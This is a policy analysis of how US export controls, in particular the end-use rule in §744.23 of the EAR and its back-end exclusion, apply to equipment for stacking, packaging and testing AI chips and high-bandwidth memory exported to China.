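# End-use and catch-all export controls as an alternative to listing chip-packaging equipment

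## How AI chips are packaged and how export controls decide what needs a licence

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments write them in two main ways. An item list names the things that need a licence, usually by type and technical performance. An end-use control requires a licence because of what the buyer will do with the item.

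Since October 2022, the United States has used both list-based and end-use controls to slow China's production of advanced chips, the kind that train and run large AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The strictest equipment controls fall mostly on "front-end" manufacturing, in which a factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer. An AI processor also has to pass through the "back end", where other machines thin, cut, stack, join, package and test the chips. The US list controls many of those machines lightly or omits them. In principle, an end-use control could cover them without listing them. Whether it does depends on fine distinctions in its wording, which are hard to follow without knowing what the machines do.

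### From finished wafers to a finished package

An AI accelerator contains many chips. TechInsights (2025) took apart Nvidia's Blackwell and found two large processor dies (a die is a single chip cut from a wafer) and eight stacks of memory in one package. Each stack had eight memory dies on top of a controller die. That makes 74 dies in total, and a fault in one can make the others unusable.

The stacks are high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each consists of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, piled up and wired vertically. The wiring runs through holes called through-silicon vias. Etching machines cut thousands of these holes into each DRAM die while it is still part of a wafer, and other machines fill them with copper. HBM4, the newest generation, has more than 20,000 vias, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a chip conference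 talk by SK hynix, the Korean company that made Blackwell's memory.

A grinder then thins the wafer from the back. SK hynix gives the height of an HBM4 stack as 775 micrometres, and the version now in production has 12 memory dies plus a base die. Each layer therefore averages less than 60 micrometres, including gaps, which is thinner than most human hair. In the 16-die version that the company is qualifying, the average would be about 46 micrometres. Silicon this thin warps easily, and SK hynix says handling it is one of the main difficulties of the process. After some work on the back of the wafer, a dicing saw or laser cuts it into separate dies.

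Next comes stacking, and manufacturers have three ways to do it:

- A thermocompression bonder presses each die onto the one below with heat, while a film fills the gap between them. The method is productive and the stack sheds heat well, but it copes badly with warped dies.
- In mass reflow, a machine places the dies and an oven melts all the solder bumps together. A moulding compound then fills the gaps. This tolerates warping better and conducts heat less well.
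- A hybrid bonder uses no solder. It places the dies at room temperature, and a later anneal above 200°C fuses oxide to oxide and copper to copper.

Hybrid bonding allows connections less than 18 micrometres apart, which is not possible with mass reflow, and SK hynix presents it as the way to build stacks of 20 or more dies. It is still expensive, and TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that the industry expects to introduce it gradually in HBM, starting in late 2026 or during 2027.

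SK hynix tests every finished stack before it is packaged with a processor, so that a bad stack does not waste the expensive parts around it. The processor wafers go through the same steps as wafers for any other chip. Texas Instruments' *Expanding our back-end manufacturing to support customer growth* describes the sequence at the company's own plants: a wafer prober touches the contacts on each die to find the good ones, other machines add solder bumps or copper pillars, and a saw separates the dies. An ordinary chip then goes almost directly into its package.

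An AI processor needs an extra layer called an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon wiring that sits under the processor and memory and carries signals between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. The leading process is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TrendForce's *Advanced packaging market trends* divides it into two operations. In the first, bonders join the dies to the interposer through tiny solder bumps. The second attaches the interposer to the package substrate, the base that connects to a circuit board. A tester then checks the finished package.

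Stacking and packaging can limit AI chip output because a processor die cannot work as an accelerator without memory beside it and an interposer beneath it. A shortage of either delays finished processors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* names logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the three principal bottlenecks, all tight since 2023, and Epoch AI's analysis puts the worst of the packaging shortage in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's chief executive still described CoWoS capacity as extremely tight in July 2026, as reported in Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found that it remained short late in the third quarter. Defective packages explain little of the shortage, since TSMC reports yields above 98% on its newest large packages. Equipment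 supply may explain more, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put equipment lead times at eight months.

Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, reports that China's largest chip equipment makers are buying their way into the technique. US controls limit their customers' access to the tools for making transistors smaller, and analysts told Hsiao that connecting chips more densely is one of the few ways left to narrow the performance gap.

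### What, where, and who for what

A company that wants to ship a bonder or a tester abroad has three things to establish: what the machine is, where it is going, and who will use it for what. (For a machine made outside the United States there is a prior matter, whether a foreign direct product rule brings it under US jurisdiction because of the American technology behind it.)

The US item list is the Commerce Control List. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 3B991, for example, the 3 stands for electronics, the B for production and test equipment, and 991 for the particular entry. Some entries are very short, such as a paragraph that covers "EUV pellicles", the membranes that protect the masks in the most advanced lithography machines, and sets no technical threshold. Others list several lines of thresholds.

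eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* defines EAR99 as the designation for any item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry on the list. BB guns, paintball guns and many industrial goods are EAR99. EAR99 items are still subject to the regulations, although most can be shipped to most places without a licence.

The Country Chart shows which destinations require a licence. Each ECCN gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism, and each reason corresponds to a column on the chart. If the buyer's country has a mark in that column, the exporter needs a licence. Even a list entry can depend on the buyer as well as the destination. For example, a shotgun with a barrel of 24 inches or more falls under one column for all buyers, and also under a second column if it is sold or resold to police.

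An end-use control starts from the third point. BIS created a new one in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced computing chips bound for a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same chip in the same building may need no licence under this rule if the data centre's customers are different.

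The data-centre rule applies to chips already on the list. A catch-all control also covers unlisted items. For example, a US company can sell an ordinary industrial pump, which is classified as EAR99, to nearly anyone, but it needs a licence if it knows the pump is going to a chemical weapons plant. In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an end-use rule for advanced chip plants, §744.23 of the EAR. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes that rule as a supplement to the list-based controls.

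An engineer with the data sheet can usually work out whether a product is on a control list, but to apply an end-use control the seller has to know the customer's business, and customers may have reasons to be vague. Companies that commented on the US chip rules asked the government to name the plants that make advanced chips, which suggests that they found these plants hard to identify. BIS responded in December 2024 by adding companies to its public list of restricted parties. It also published eight more "red flags", warning signs that should make a seller look again at a deal, and told exporters that they still had to check for themselves.

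### Where packaging tools sit on the US list

The packaging tools that people often call "unlisted" fall into two legal categories. Some are EAR99 and have no entry on the control list. Others are listed under ECCN 3B991, for manufacturing equipment, or 3B992, for inspection and test equipment. The only reason for control under these two entries is anti-terrorism, and China has no mark in that column of the Country Chart. A 3B991 bonder and an EAR99 moulding press can therefore both go to China without a licence on classification alone.

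The table matches the main tools with the closest wording in the export controls. The right-hand column is an interpretation of that wording, and an exporter assessing a particular model could reach a different answer or ask BIS for a ruling.

| Tool | Nearest wording | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Grinder | 3B991: equipment specially designed for back-side processing of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres and their later separation | Listed if designed for such thin wafers; single-side lapping and polishing machines are exempt |
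| Dicing saw | The same paragraph | Unclear for a saw sold on its own |
| Thermocompression bonder | 3B991: certain die bonders, and machines that make multiple bonds in one operation | Probably listed |
| Hybrid bonder | The same two paragraphs | Depends on the design |
| Reflow oven, moulding press | None in 3B991 | Probably EAR99 |
| Wafer prober | 3B992: positions finer than 3.5 micrometres, or tests devices with more than 68 terminals, or tests above 1 GHz | Listed |
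| Tester for processors | 3B992: functional testing above 20 MHz, or above 10 MHz for packages with more than 68 terminals | Listed |
| Tester for memory | The same paragraph, which exempts testers specially designed for memories | Probably EAR99 |

A die bonder comes under 3B991 if it is specially designed for "hybrid integrated circuits", its stage travels more than 37.5 millimetres in each direction, and it places dies to within 10 micrometres. "Hybrid" here means a unit that combines several chips or components, at least one of them bare, and is unrelated to hybrid bonding. A memory stack or an AI package arguably fits that description. The accuracy condition excludes very little, because where contacts are 18 micrometres apart, a die placed 10 micrometres off would be nearer to the wrong contact than to the right one.

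The paragraph on multiple bonds could also cover some bonders. Its examples, such as tape bonders and beam lead bonders, come from older kinds of packaging, but a thermocompression bonder that presses down a die with thousands of bumps surely makes multiple bonds in a single operation. A hybrid bonder is harder to classify because the copper joints form later, during the anneal, which may happen in a separate machine. Two bonders that do the same job in a memory plant could therefore be classified differently.

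The controls also divide test equipment oddly. HBM4 has 16,148 small bumps on its base die, so any prober that can test it far exceeds the 68-terminal threshold and falls under 3B992. The memory tester connected to that prober is exempt, even though it checks one of the three components that limit AI chip production. These thresholds seem to reflect the age of the entries more than any judgement about AI.

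Some chipmaking tools fall under stricter entries, ECCNs 3B993 and 3B994, which carry regional stability controls as well as the anti-terrorism one. These entries cover ion implanters, etchers, deposition and lithography machines, and certain annealing, cleaning and inspection tools, but they do not list bonders, grinders or dicing saws. The only step in the stacking process they might cover is cutting the vias. An etcher falls under 3B993 if it combines pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under half a second, and a wafer holder with ten or more separately heated zones. These conditions concern the machine's features, so they apply whether it etches transistors or vias.

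All of this was in force on 12 August 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since amended the list through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule's summary covers data centres, chip sales to five more countries, and the checks that chipmakers and packaging companies must carry out before exporting advanced logic chips. It mentions no change to the entries for packaging equipment.

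For most of these tools, whether an export to China needs a licence depends on who the buyer is and what the buyer plans to do. The rule most likely to apply is the one for advanced chip plants. Whether it does depends on whether a company that stacks and packages chips, but makes no transistors, is engaged in "production" as the rule uses the word. The answer also matters for an international AI treaty. If a requirement based on purpose can cover a bonder that nobody has listed, a treaty might not need an item list, and its members would not have to renegotiate the text each time the machines changed.

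## The US licence rule for goods used in advanced chip plants

The rule for advanced chip plants is §744.23 of the EAR. Its text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, adds licence requirements to those of the item list. Paragraph (a)(2) covers goods that a chip plant will use, and paragraph (a)(4) covers goods that a maker of chip tools will use. (The remaining parts deal with supercomputers and with AI chips bound for Chinese-owned companies outside China.)

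Both paragraphs apply to goods, software and technology going to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. They cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country, such as when an item already in China gets a new user or use.

### When the seller knows what the plant makes

Suppose a US company receives an order from China for a moulding press, which encloses a finished stack of chips in resin. The press is probably EAR99, so the item list does not stop the sale. The seller still has to ask what the buyer's plant produces.

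Under paragraph (a)(2)(i), the seller needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows that the buyer will use the item to develop or produce chips at a "facility" where advanced-node chips are produced. The paragraph has no technical threshold or minimum value, so it covers the press and would also cover a single screw for the production line.

The paragraph covers an item only if the buyer will use it to develop or produce chips, so canteen equipment would not count, even at China's most advanced plant. But the chips made with the item need not be advanced. If a building has one line for AI processors and another for simple power chips, a tool for the power-chip line still needs a licence, because the paragraph depends on what the building produces.

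The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* describes a facility as a building or outdoor area in which people use something built or installed for a particular purpose, so each building counts separately. Early readers asked whether the word meant the plant that makes the circuits or the outside contractor that later assembles and tests the chips. According to BIS guidance reproduced by the National Law Review, it means the building where production at the restricted technology level occurs. A packaging hall across the road from an advanced plant is not an advanced facility just because it is near one. Whether it could be one in its own right depends on paragraph (a)(5), the back-end exclusion.

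A chip is "advanced-node" if it meets any one of several tests in the same definitions:

- A logic chip, such as a processor, counts if the manufacturer made it at the "16/14 nanometre" generation or a later one, or if it has a non-planar transistor design. Non-planar transistors rise above the surface of the wafer instead of lying flat on it.
- A NAND chip, the flash memory in phones and storage drives, counts if it has 128 or more layers.
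- DRAM has three thresholds of its own, one of which is a count of through-silicon vias.

The definition refers to a 2016 industry roadmap, in which "16/14 nanometre" is the name of a generation and does not correspond to any one length on the chip. The transistor test is separate, so a chip from an older generation still counts if its transistors are three-dimensional. The layers in the NAND test are layers of memory cells that the manufacturer builds up on one wafer, not separate dies stacked together as in HBM.

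The rule still applies after delivery. A Chinese company that bought a US press for an older plant would need a licence before moving it to a building where it makes advanced processors. One commenter on the original rule doubted that this could work, saying that some Chinese chip plants resell single tools or whole production lines to makers of military products. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that such transfers already needed its permission. It added that toolmakers usually have staff on site and that Chinese import certificates, which some licences require, help it detect diversion. The point about staff is more convincing for a complex machine with resident engineers than for an oven or a press that the buyer can run alone.

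### When the seller does not know

The rule depends on the seller's "knowledge", which under the EAR includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will become true. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them, for example by keeping its sales staff from asking what a customer makes.

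Paragraph (a)(2)(ii) covers far fewer goods. It applies when the seller knows that the buyer will use the item to develop or produce chips at a plant in one of the restricted countries, but does not know whether the plant makes advanced ones. In that case, the seller needs a licence only for items in four of the five groups in Category 3 of the control list, the electronics category: production and test equipment, materials, software and technology. The requirement does not cover the fifth group, which includes finished chips and other components, or anything that is EAR99.

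For packaging tools, this means that the difference between a low-level list entry and no entry matters. A 3B991 bonder and an EAR99 moulding press are treated alike on classification alone, but their licence requirements can differ when the buyer is a chip plant. The table does not reflect the back-end exclusion, which may remove the licence requirement for both.

| What the seller knows about the plant | 3B991 bonder | EAR99 moulding press |
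|---|---|---|
| It makes advanced-node chips | Licence | Licence |
| It makes chips, but the level is unknown | Licence | No licence |
| It makes only older chips | No licence | No licence |

In the middle row, the two sellers have different incentives. The bonder company has a reason to investigate, because it can avoid the licence requirement only by establishing that the plant makes no advanced chips. The press company gains nothing by finding out more. The ban on deliberate ignorance limits how far it can exploit this, but the press company may still ship if it only suspects that the plant is advanced and has no evidence that makes this highly probable.

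Reflow ovens and most memory testers are probably in the same position as the press. The testers matter most because they check HBM. The gap is probably small for China's best-known chipmakers, because their products are public and their suppliers could hardly claim not to know about them. It is likely to be larger for new plants, companies with many buildings, and sales through distributors.

Paragraph (a)(2)(iii), which does not apply to machines, requires a licence for chip design software and related technology if the seller knows that someone will use them to design an advanced-node chip for production in one of the restricted countries.

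### Warning signs

Two of the eight red flags that BIS added in December 2024 bear directly on the questions above.

If a factory that supposedly makes only older chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones, the seller should suspect that the factory makes advanced chips or plans to. Another warning sign is a physical connection between the customer's building and one where advanced production takes place. The seller may have good evidence about the building at the delivery address, but a tool, or the wafers it works on, can easily move through a connecting passage. Treating the connection as a warning sign partly makes up for the narrow meaning of "facility".

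A red flag does not by itself create a licence requirement, but the seller has to look into it and find an innocent explanation. If the seller ships without one and the item turns out to be for an advanced plant, the ignored warning is evidence of conscious disregard, which counts as knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the new red flags from 2 December 2024, the day the rule took effect, but gave companies until 31 December to comply with the new equipment controls.

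Mismatched orders are easiest to spot when the tool has no plausible use in an older plant, as with some lithography machines. Packaging tools are often less distinctive. A bonder that can join contacts a few micrometres apart would look odd in an order from a company that packages cheap car chips, but a reflow oven probably would not.

### How BIS decides on applications

A company that needs a licence under paragraph (a)(2) has to apply for one, because none of the "licence exceptions" in the EAR overrides this paragraph. Licence exceptions are standing permissions that let exporters ship controlled goods without applying if they meet certain conditions.

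When reviewing an application, BIS considers the level of technology, the customers, the applicant's compliance plans, and "contract sanctity", meaning whether the parties had already signed a contract when the control was introduced. Whether BIS starts by presuming approval or denial depends mostly on who owns the buyer. It applies a presumption of denial to applications for the restricted countries and for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. It presumes approval if the buyer has its headquarters in the United States or in a partner country in Country Groups A:5 or A:6, and is not majority-owned by a company from a restricted country. A Korean company's plant in China can therefore expect to get a tool that a Chinese company's plant would probably not get.

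BIS also reviews some licence applications case by case, presuming neither approval nor denial. This applies to some computing chips and to any item with a foreign-made equivalent that does the same job and does not need a licence under §744.23. The provision for foreign equivalents could matter a great deal for packaging equipment. If a Chinese plant can buy a similar moulding press from a foreign company outside the rule, the US seller can ask BIS for case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. The seller would still need a licence, and BIS could still refuse.

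This policy responds to many companies' complaint about the 2022 rule. They argued that controls by the United States alone would lead foreign companies to "design out" American products, which would do lasting harm to US toolmakers and have little effect on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered in 2023 that its review policies now took account of how easily a buyer could replace an item. This concession seems reasonable from the seller's side, but it also means the rule is likely to be weakest for tools with the most foreign competition.

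The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its review policy again in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of finished chips such as Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the exporter meets conditions on US supply, security and testing. The rule made no similar change for manufacturing equipment. An application to sell even a screw to a Chinese-owned advanced plant still starts from a presumption of denial, unless a foreign equivalent exists or another ground for case-by-case review applies.

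In the same document, BIS estimated that the change would bring in about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial. If so, the number of refusals under §744.23 will understate the rule's effect, since some companies will not apply.

### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

A Chinese plant that cannot buy a foreign bonder may buy one from a Chinese company, which may need foreign parts to make it. Paragraph (a)(4) covers those parts by requiring a licence for items on the control list that are going to China, or another restricted country, for the development or production of certain kinds of chip equipment.

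The paragraph identifies that equipment by list entry, including the stricter entries for front-end tools and, apart from a few sub-paragraphs, 3B991 and 3B992. Entry 3B991 covers certain die bonders and 3B992 covers probers and processor testers, so a listed part for a Chinese maker of any of these needs a licence, while one for a Chinese moulding press does not if the press matches no entry. The Chinese machine serves only to identify the use, so it need not itself be subject to the EAR under the indirect-export provision.

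The bonder's parts can come from any category of the list. Cameras, lasers and control electronics may have their own entries, and fairly ordinary chips can come under 3A991, a low-level entry for integrated circuits. A part designed specially for a listed bonder may fall under 3B991 along with the machine. An ordinary screw is not on the list, so a US company may sell it to the bonder's manufacturer without a licence under this paragraph, but the company would need one under paragraph (a)(2)(i) to sell the same screw for a production line at an advanced chip plant.

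The paragraph also covers indirect sales, because toolmakers could otherwise try to avoid it by buying through another country. Suppose a camera company in Malaysia puts a listed US sensor into a camera module, and a Chinese company builds the module into a bonder. The US supplier needs a licence if it knows about the plan, even if the Chinese company builds the bonder at a factory outside China.

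In October 2023, BIS limited the paragraph to parts for front-end equipment, so Chinese makers of bonders and testers could buy listed US parts without a licence under this rule. BIS removed the limit in December 2024, before China's largest equipment makers began entering hybrid bonding through acquisitions. Those companies therefore cannot count on US components for the bonders they hope to build, at least where the finished machine would match a list entry.

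The wording of the back-end exclusion confines it to paragraph (a)(2), so it does not apply to (a)(4). If the exclusion covers the work of a Chinese packaging plant, a US company may be free to ship the plant a finished 3B991 bonder, yet need a licence to sell a listed control chip to the Chinese company that builds a competing machine. This makes some sense given that the Bureau of Industry and Security describes its equipment controls as a response to China's aim of an "independent and controllable" chip industry, since a country that imports its bonders still depends on others for them. But controlling the parts and not the finished machine is an odd way to limit the number of AI chips that China can package.

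The paragraph is more lenient in some ways than the one on chip plants. Certain licence exceptions can override it. In 2023, BIS also created a temporary general licence for toolmakers from the United States and partner countries that rely on Chinese suppliers for less sensitive parts. The licence was meant to give them time to find suppliers elsewhere or apply for individual licences. The presumptions of denial and approval are the same as for chip plants.

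### Changes since 2022

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 7 October 2022, created §744.23. From the start, the section had separate controls for goods used to make advanced chips and goods used to make chip tools, but it applied only to China. BIS added Macau in January 2023 because exporters could have used it as a route into the mainland.

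The 2022 rule drew 43 public comments. Many objected that it was too broad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that it had taken a "scalpel approach". In October 2023, BIS revised the rule, reorganising the end-use provisions and adding "advanced-node integrated circuits" to the EAR's defined terms so that exporters could find the thresholds in one place. BIS corrected that text in April 2024 with a further rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

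The December 2024 rule made larger changes. Besides extending paragraph (a)(4) to parts for back-end tools, BIS revised the definition of advanced DRAM. It also removed from paragraph (a)(2) companies with a "Footnote 5" mark on the Entity List, the US list of named foreign parties, which now face separate requirements. BIS conceded in the same rule that narrowly drawn controls tend to be more complicated than broad ones. Whether a packaging tool needs a licence can depend on its list entry, the building it is going to, the owner of that building and what the seller knows about all three.

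BIS did not change the main tests for chip plants and toolmakers in 2026. The January rule changed only the review standards in paragraph (d). In November, BIS put its new control on data centres in a separate section, §744.24, and rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 measure that had also amended §744.23. Neither the agency's summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's overview describes any change to the paragraphs on chip plants or toolmakers.

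## Whether packaging counts as production under US rules

Packaging is part of production under the general definition in §772.1 of the EAR, which covers all production stages. When the Bureau of Industry and Security explained the term in 2023, it gave manufacture, integration and assembly as examples and noted that the definition also lists testing. Mounting a processor and its memory on an interposer is assembly in the ordinary sense. On this definition alone, a Chinese plant that packages AI processors would be producing advanced-node chips, and a US company would need a licence to sell it a bonder, a moulding press or even a screw.

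The back-end exclusion reverses that result for the rule on advanced chip plants. In paragraph (a)(5) of §744.23, the Bureau of Industry and Security excludes assembly, testing, packaging and other back-end work from "production" for the purposes of paragraph (a)(2), provided that the work does not change the chip's "technology level". The general definition is unchanged, so packaging can still count as production in other parts of the EAR.

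### How BIS left packaging out

The original rule of October 2022 did not contain the exclusion. It covered goods for a "semiconductor fabrication" facility that "fabricates" advanced chips, which left some doubt about whether it applied to the contractors who package them. On 28 October 2022, three weeks after releasing the rule, BIS said the controls do not cover later steps such as assembly, test and packaging if these leave the technology level unchanged, according to the National Law Review. BIS took the same position in guidance it posted in January 2023.

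In October 2023, BIS changed the rule to apply to plants "where production occurs" instead of plants that fabricate. Some companies had taken "fabrication" to mean only the clean room or the production floor, but BIS also wanted to cover places where late-stage product engineering or early manufacturing steps occur. It chose "production" because the EAR already defined that word. That definition includes assembly and testing, so the new wording alone would have covered packaging plants that the earlier guidance had exempted. In the same rule, BIS added paragraph (a)(5), which turned the guidance into regulation.

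To qualify, a manufacturing step must be a back-end step and must not alter the technology level. Paragraph (a)(5) gives examples of back-end steps but defines neither term. The 2023 rule is also inconsistent about which level matters, since BIS wrote "integrated circuit technology level" in some places and "semiconductor technology level" in others. This ambiguity makes no difference for most packaging, because putting a processor in a package does not change the size or shape of its transistors. Stacking memory is a harder case and may fail the second condition.

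BIS put a matching exclusion into §744.6(d)(3), which restricts what US persons may do to support advanced chip production in China, even with equipment outside US jurisdiction. Without the exclusion, an American engineer might have needed a licence to repair a Japanese bonder on the packaging line of an advanced plant.

### What the makers of test equipment asked for

BIS presented the exclusion as a response to public comments, which it grouped under numbered topics. Topics 29, 30 and 34 concern test equipment. BIS did not name the companies that commented, and one company may have sent more than one of the comments.

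In Topic 29, a maker of test equipment asked BIS to exempt goods used only in back-end work, including certain listed testers and EAR99 items. Its machines check chips that other machines have made. As the company read the 2022 rule, a tester needed a licence if the customer used it at a covered plant. The company argued that this made no sense as policy because its testers did not affect the features that make a chip advanced. BIS agreed and pointed to the new paragraph.

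The company that commented in Topic 30 asked BIS to confirm that automated test equipment is "use" equipment, not "production" equipment. The EAR defines "use" as operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing an item, and the company argued that a tester only checks something that already exists. BIS refused because the definition of "production" specifically lists testing, but added that the exclusion should address the company's concerns anyway.

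The company had asked for this ruling under three parts of the EAR: §744.23, the controls on US persons, and the foreign direct product rule for companies on the Entity List. If BIS had agreed that testing was "use", testers might have escaped all three. The exclusion helps them only where BIS wrote it in. It also left BIS free to count testing as production, which it did in a rule 14 months later.

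Topic 34 is about which testers qualify for the exclusion. The comment distinguished process-control equipment, which takes measurements during fabrication to check that deposition, lithography and other machines are working properly, from screening equipment, which checks whether individual finished devices are good enough to ship. BIS accepted the distinction. It wrote that process-control equipment appears to belong to the front end, while screening equipment qualifies for the exclusion if the buyer uses it exclusively in back-end stages that leave the technology level unchanged.

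A wafer prober falls between the two because it tests dies while they are still part of a wafer, often in the plant that made them. BIS's answer suggests that the purpose of the test matters more than where it takes place, so a prober that only sorts good dies from bad would qualify. A prober whose measurements also help engineers adjust the fabrication process might not, because of the word "exclusively".

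### When packaging does count

In December 2024, BIS brought more foreign-made chip equipment under US jurisdiction, partly based on the chips inside it. For example, a bonder built in Singapore may be subject to the EAR if it contains a control chip made with tools derived from US technology, depending on the bonder's list entry and buyer.

To apply this test, an exporter has to know which steps count as producing the control chip. In a note to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that production includes fabrication in a wafer "as well as assembly, testing, and packaging". A chip that a factory made without any US tools could therefore still bring the bonder under US jurisdiction if a contractor later used a US tool to test or package the chip. BIS described the note as consistent with how it already applied its foreign direct product rules to chips.

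The note does not legally contradict the exclusion, since the exclusion applies only to paragraph (a)(2) of §744.23 and the note applies to a different section. But it is strange that packaging an AI processor in China with the Singapore bonder is not production under the rule on advanced chip plants, while packaging the bonder's own control chip is production when BIS decides whether it has jurisdiction over the bonder. The wide meaning gives BIS more jurisdiction, and the narrow one spares exporters a licence requirement that BIS did not want to impose.

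Packaging companies also have a part in the controls on finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a, a list entry for high-performance chips, unless the exporter can overcome that presumption. This applies to packaging contractors as well as to the foundries that make the wafers, and BIS keeps a list of approved contractors. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule left both groups with fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the chip's designer is not "approved" or "authorized". BIS said the change would give the government "critical oversight" of companies that seek to use advanced chip production in third countries. BIS therefore relies on packaging companies to help stop AI chips from reaching the wrong buyers, but its main end-use rule for chip plants mostly does not cover the equipment they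 buy.

Other US agencies define packaging to suit their own purposes. In customs law, a product generally comes from the last country where a company "substantially transformed" it, and US customs rulings have often held that assembling bare dies into finished chips meets this test. A processor made in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia may therefore count as Malaysian. The CHIPS Act of 2022 created a tax credit to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States, and the Treasury's regulations count packaging as semiconductor manufacturing, alongside wafer production and fabrication. A packaging plant in Arizona can therefore qualify as a manufacturer.

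### Should packaging be exempt?

The comment in Topic 29 makes a good case for exempting testers, but a weaker one for bonders. A tester checks whether a chip works without changing it, whereas a bonder joins a processor to the memory and wiring it needs to work as an AI accelerator. BIS had already exempted assembly and packaging in its guidance when it replied to the comment in 2023, and it gave no separate reasons for exempting them in that reply.

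A better argument for including bonders in the exclusion is that the rule applies to whole buildings. Without the exclusion, a building where a packaging contractor handled even one advanced chip would count as an advanced facility. Everything subject to the EAR that the contractor bought for chip work there would then need a licence, including parts for lines that package cheap car chips. Many of the advanced chips in such a building might be ordinary phone processors that a foreign company had designed and made elsewhere.

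BIS seems to have wanted to avoid disrupting this kind of trade. Its 2023 rule left out buildings where companies only develop chips, because it did not want to cover places that design consumer products such as smartphone chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024) describes another concession from the same period, a temporary general licence for supply-chain work such as assembly, inspection and testing. The licence covered recipients located in China and other restricted countries but not headquartered there.

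Foreign competition is a further reason for restraint. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2024) objects to the 2022 rule's controls on unlisted items, describing them as novel, complex and unilateral. In later comments, the association said that companies from Japan, Korea, Taiwan, Israel and the Netherlands could sell unlisted equipment to advanced Chinese plants, while US companies could not. It also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress found that unilateral controls are generally less effective for items that are widely available abroad. The association was writing about chip equipment in general, but its point applies especially to packaging tools, because few strict list entries cover them.

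The main objection to the exclusion is that it depends on a chip's technology level and takes no account of how many chips a plant can finish. A Chinese company that doubles its capacity to package AI processors can double its output of usable accelerators, if it has enough dies and memory, without changing the technology level of any chip. This omission is important because packaging and memory have been two of the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production.

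This was easier to justify when front-end controls seemed likely to keep China from making advanced processors at all. By January 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association was citing press reports of a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip in a Huawei phone as a sign that the controls were failing, and using them to argue against strict unilateral rules. The same evidence could support controls on packaging, because a country that can make the processor dies needs packaging equipment to turn them into accelerators.

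The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has moved some way in that direction. In a December 2024 rule, it ended its relief for parts going to Chinese makers of packaging and test equipment. It also placed new controls on certain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it said provides memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need. It left paragraph (a)(5) in place.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, treats packaging as part of chip production. It provides for monitoring the fabrication of logic chips and HBM, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. Monitoring would start with fabrication, and an annex would specify the full set of activities. The treaty's executive council could also limit the total number of AI chips produced each year. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would need to know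 how many chips the parties can finish, as well as how advanced each one is.

The exclusion looks reasonable for general-purpose testers and for contractors that package all kinds of chips, but it is hard to defend for equipment that a plant will use mainly to join processors to HBM. BIS could probably narrow the exclusion so it no longer covers that equipment and still avoid most of the disruption of a full repeal.

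### The same bonder at three addresses

Paragraph (a)(2)(i) uses the word "production" twice. An item needs a licence only if the buyer will use it for the development or production of chips and the building where it will be used is one where production of advanced-node chips occurs. The exclusion applies to "production" in both places.

Suppose a US company sells the same model of thermocompression bonder, listed under 3B991, to three customers in China. None of them is on the Entity List, BIS has not sent the seller a notice about any of them, and the bonding does not alter the technology level of the chips. The table shows how the rule appears to apply.

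| Where the bonder goes | Does the building count as an advanced plant? | Does the work count as development or production? | Licence under (a)(2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standalone packaging house | No | No | No |
| A packaging line inside an advanced plant | Yes | No | No |
| A pilot packaging line inside the same plant | Yes | Probably, as development | Probably |

A sale to a packaging house meets neither condition, because it makes no transistors and packaging does not count as production for this purpose. The seller does not have to know how advanced the chips are. Paragraph (a)(2)(ii) requires a licence for a listed tool when the level of the plant is unknown, but it applies only to a building where someone produces chips.

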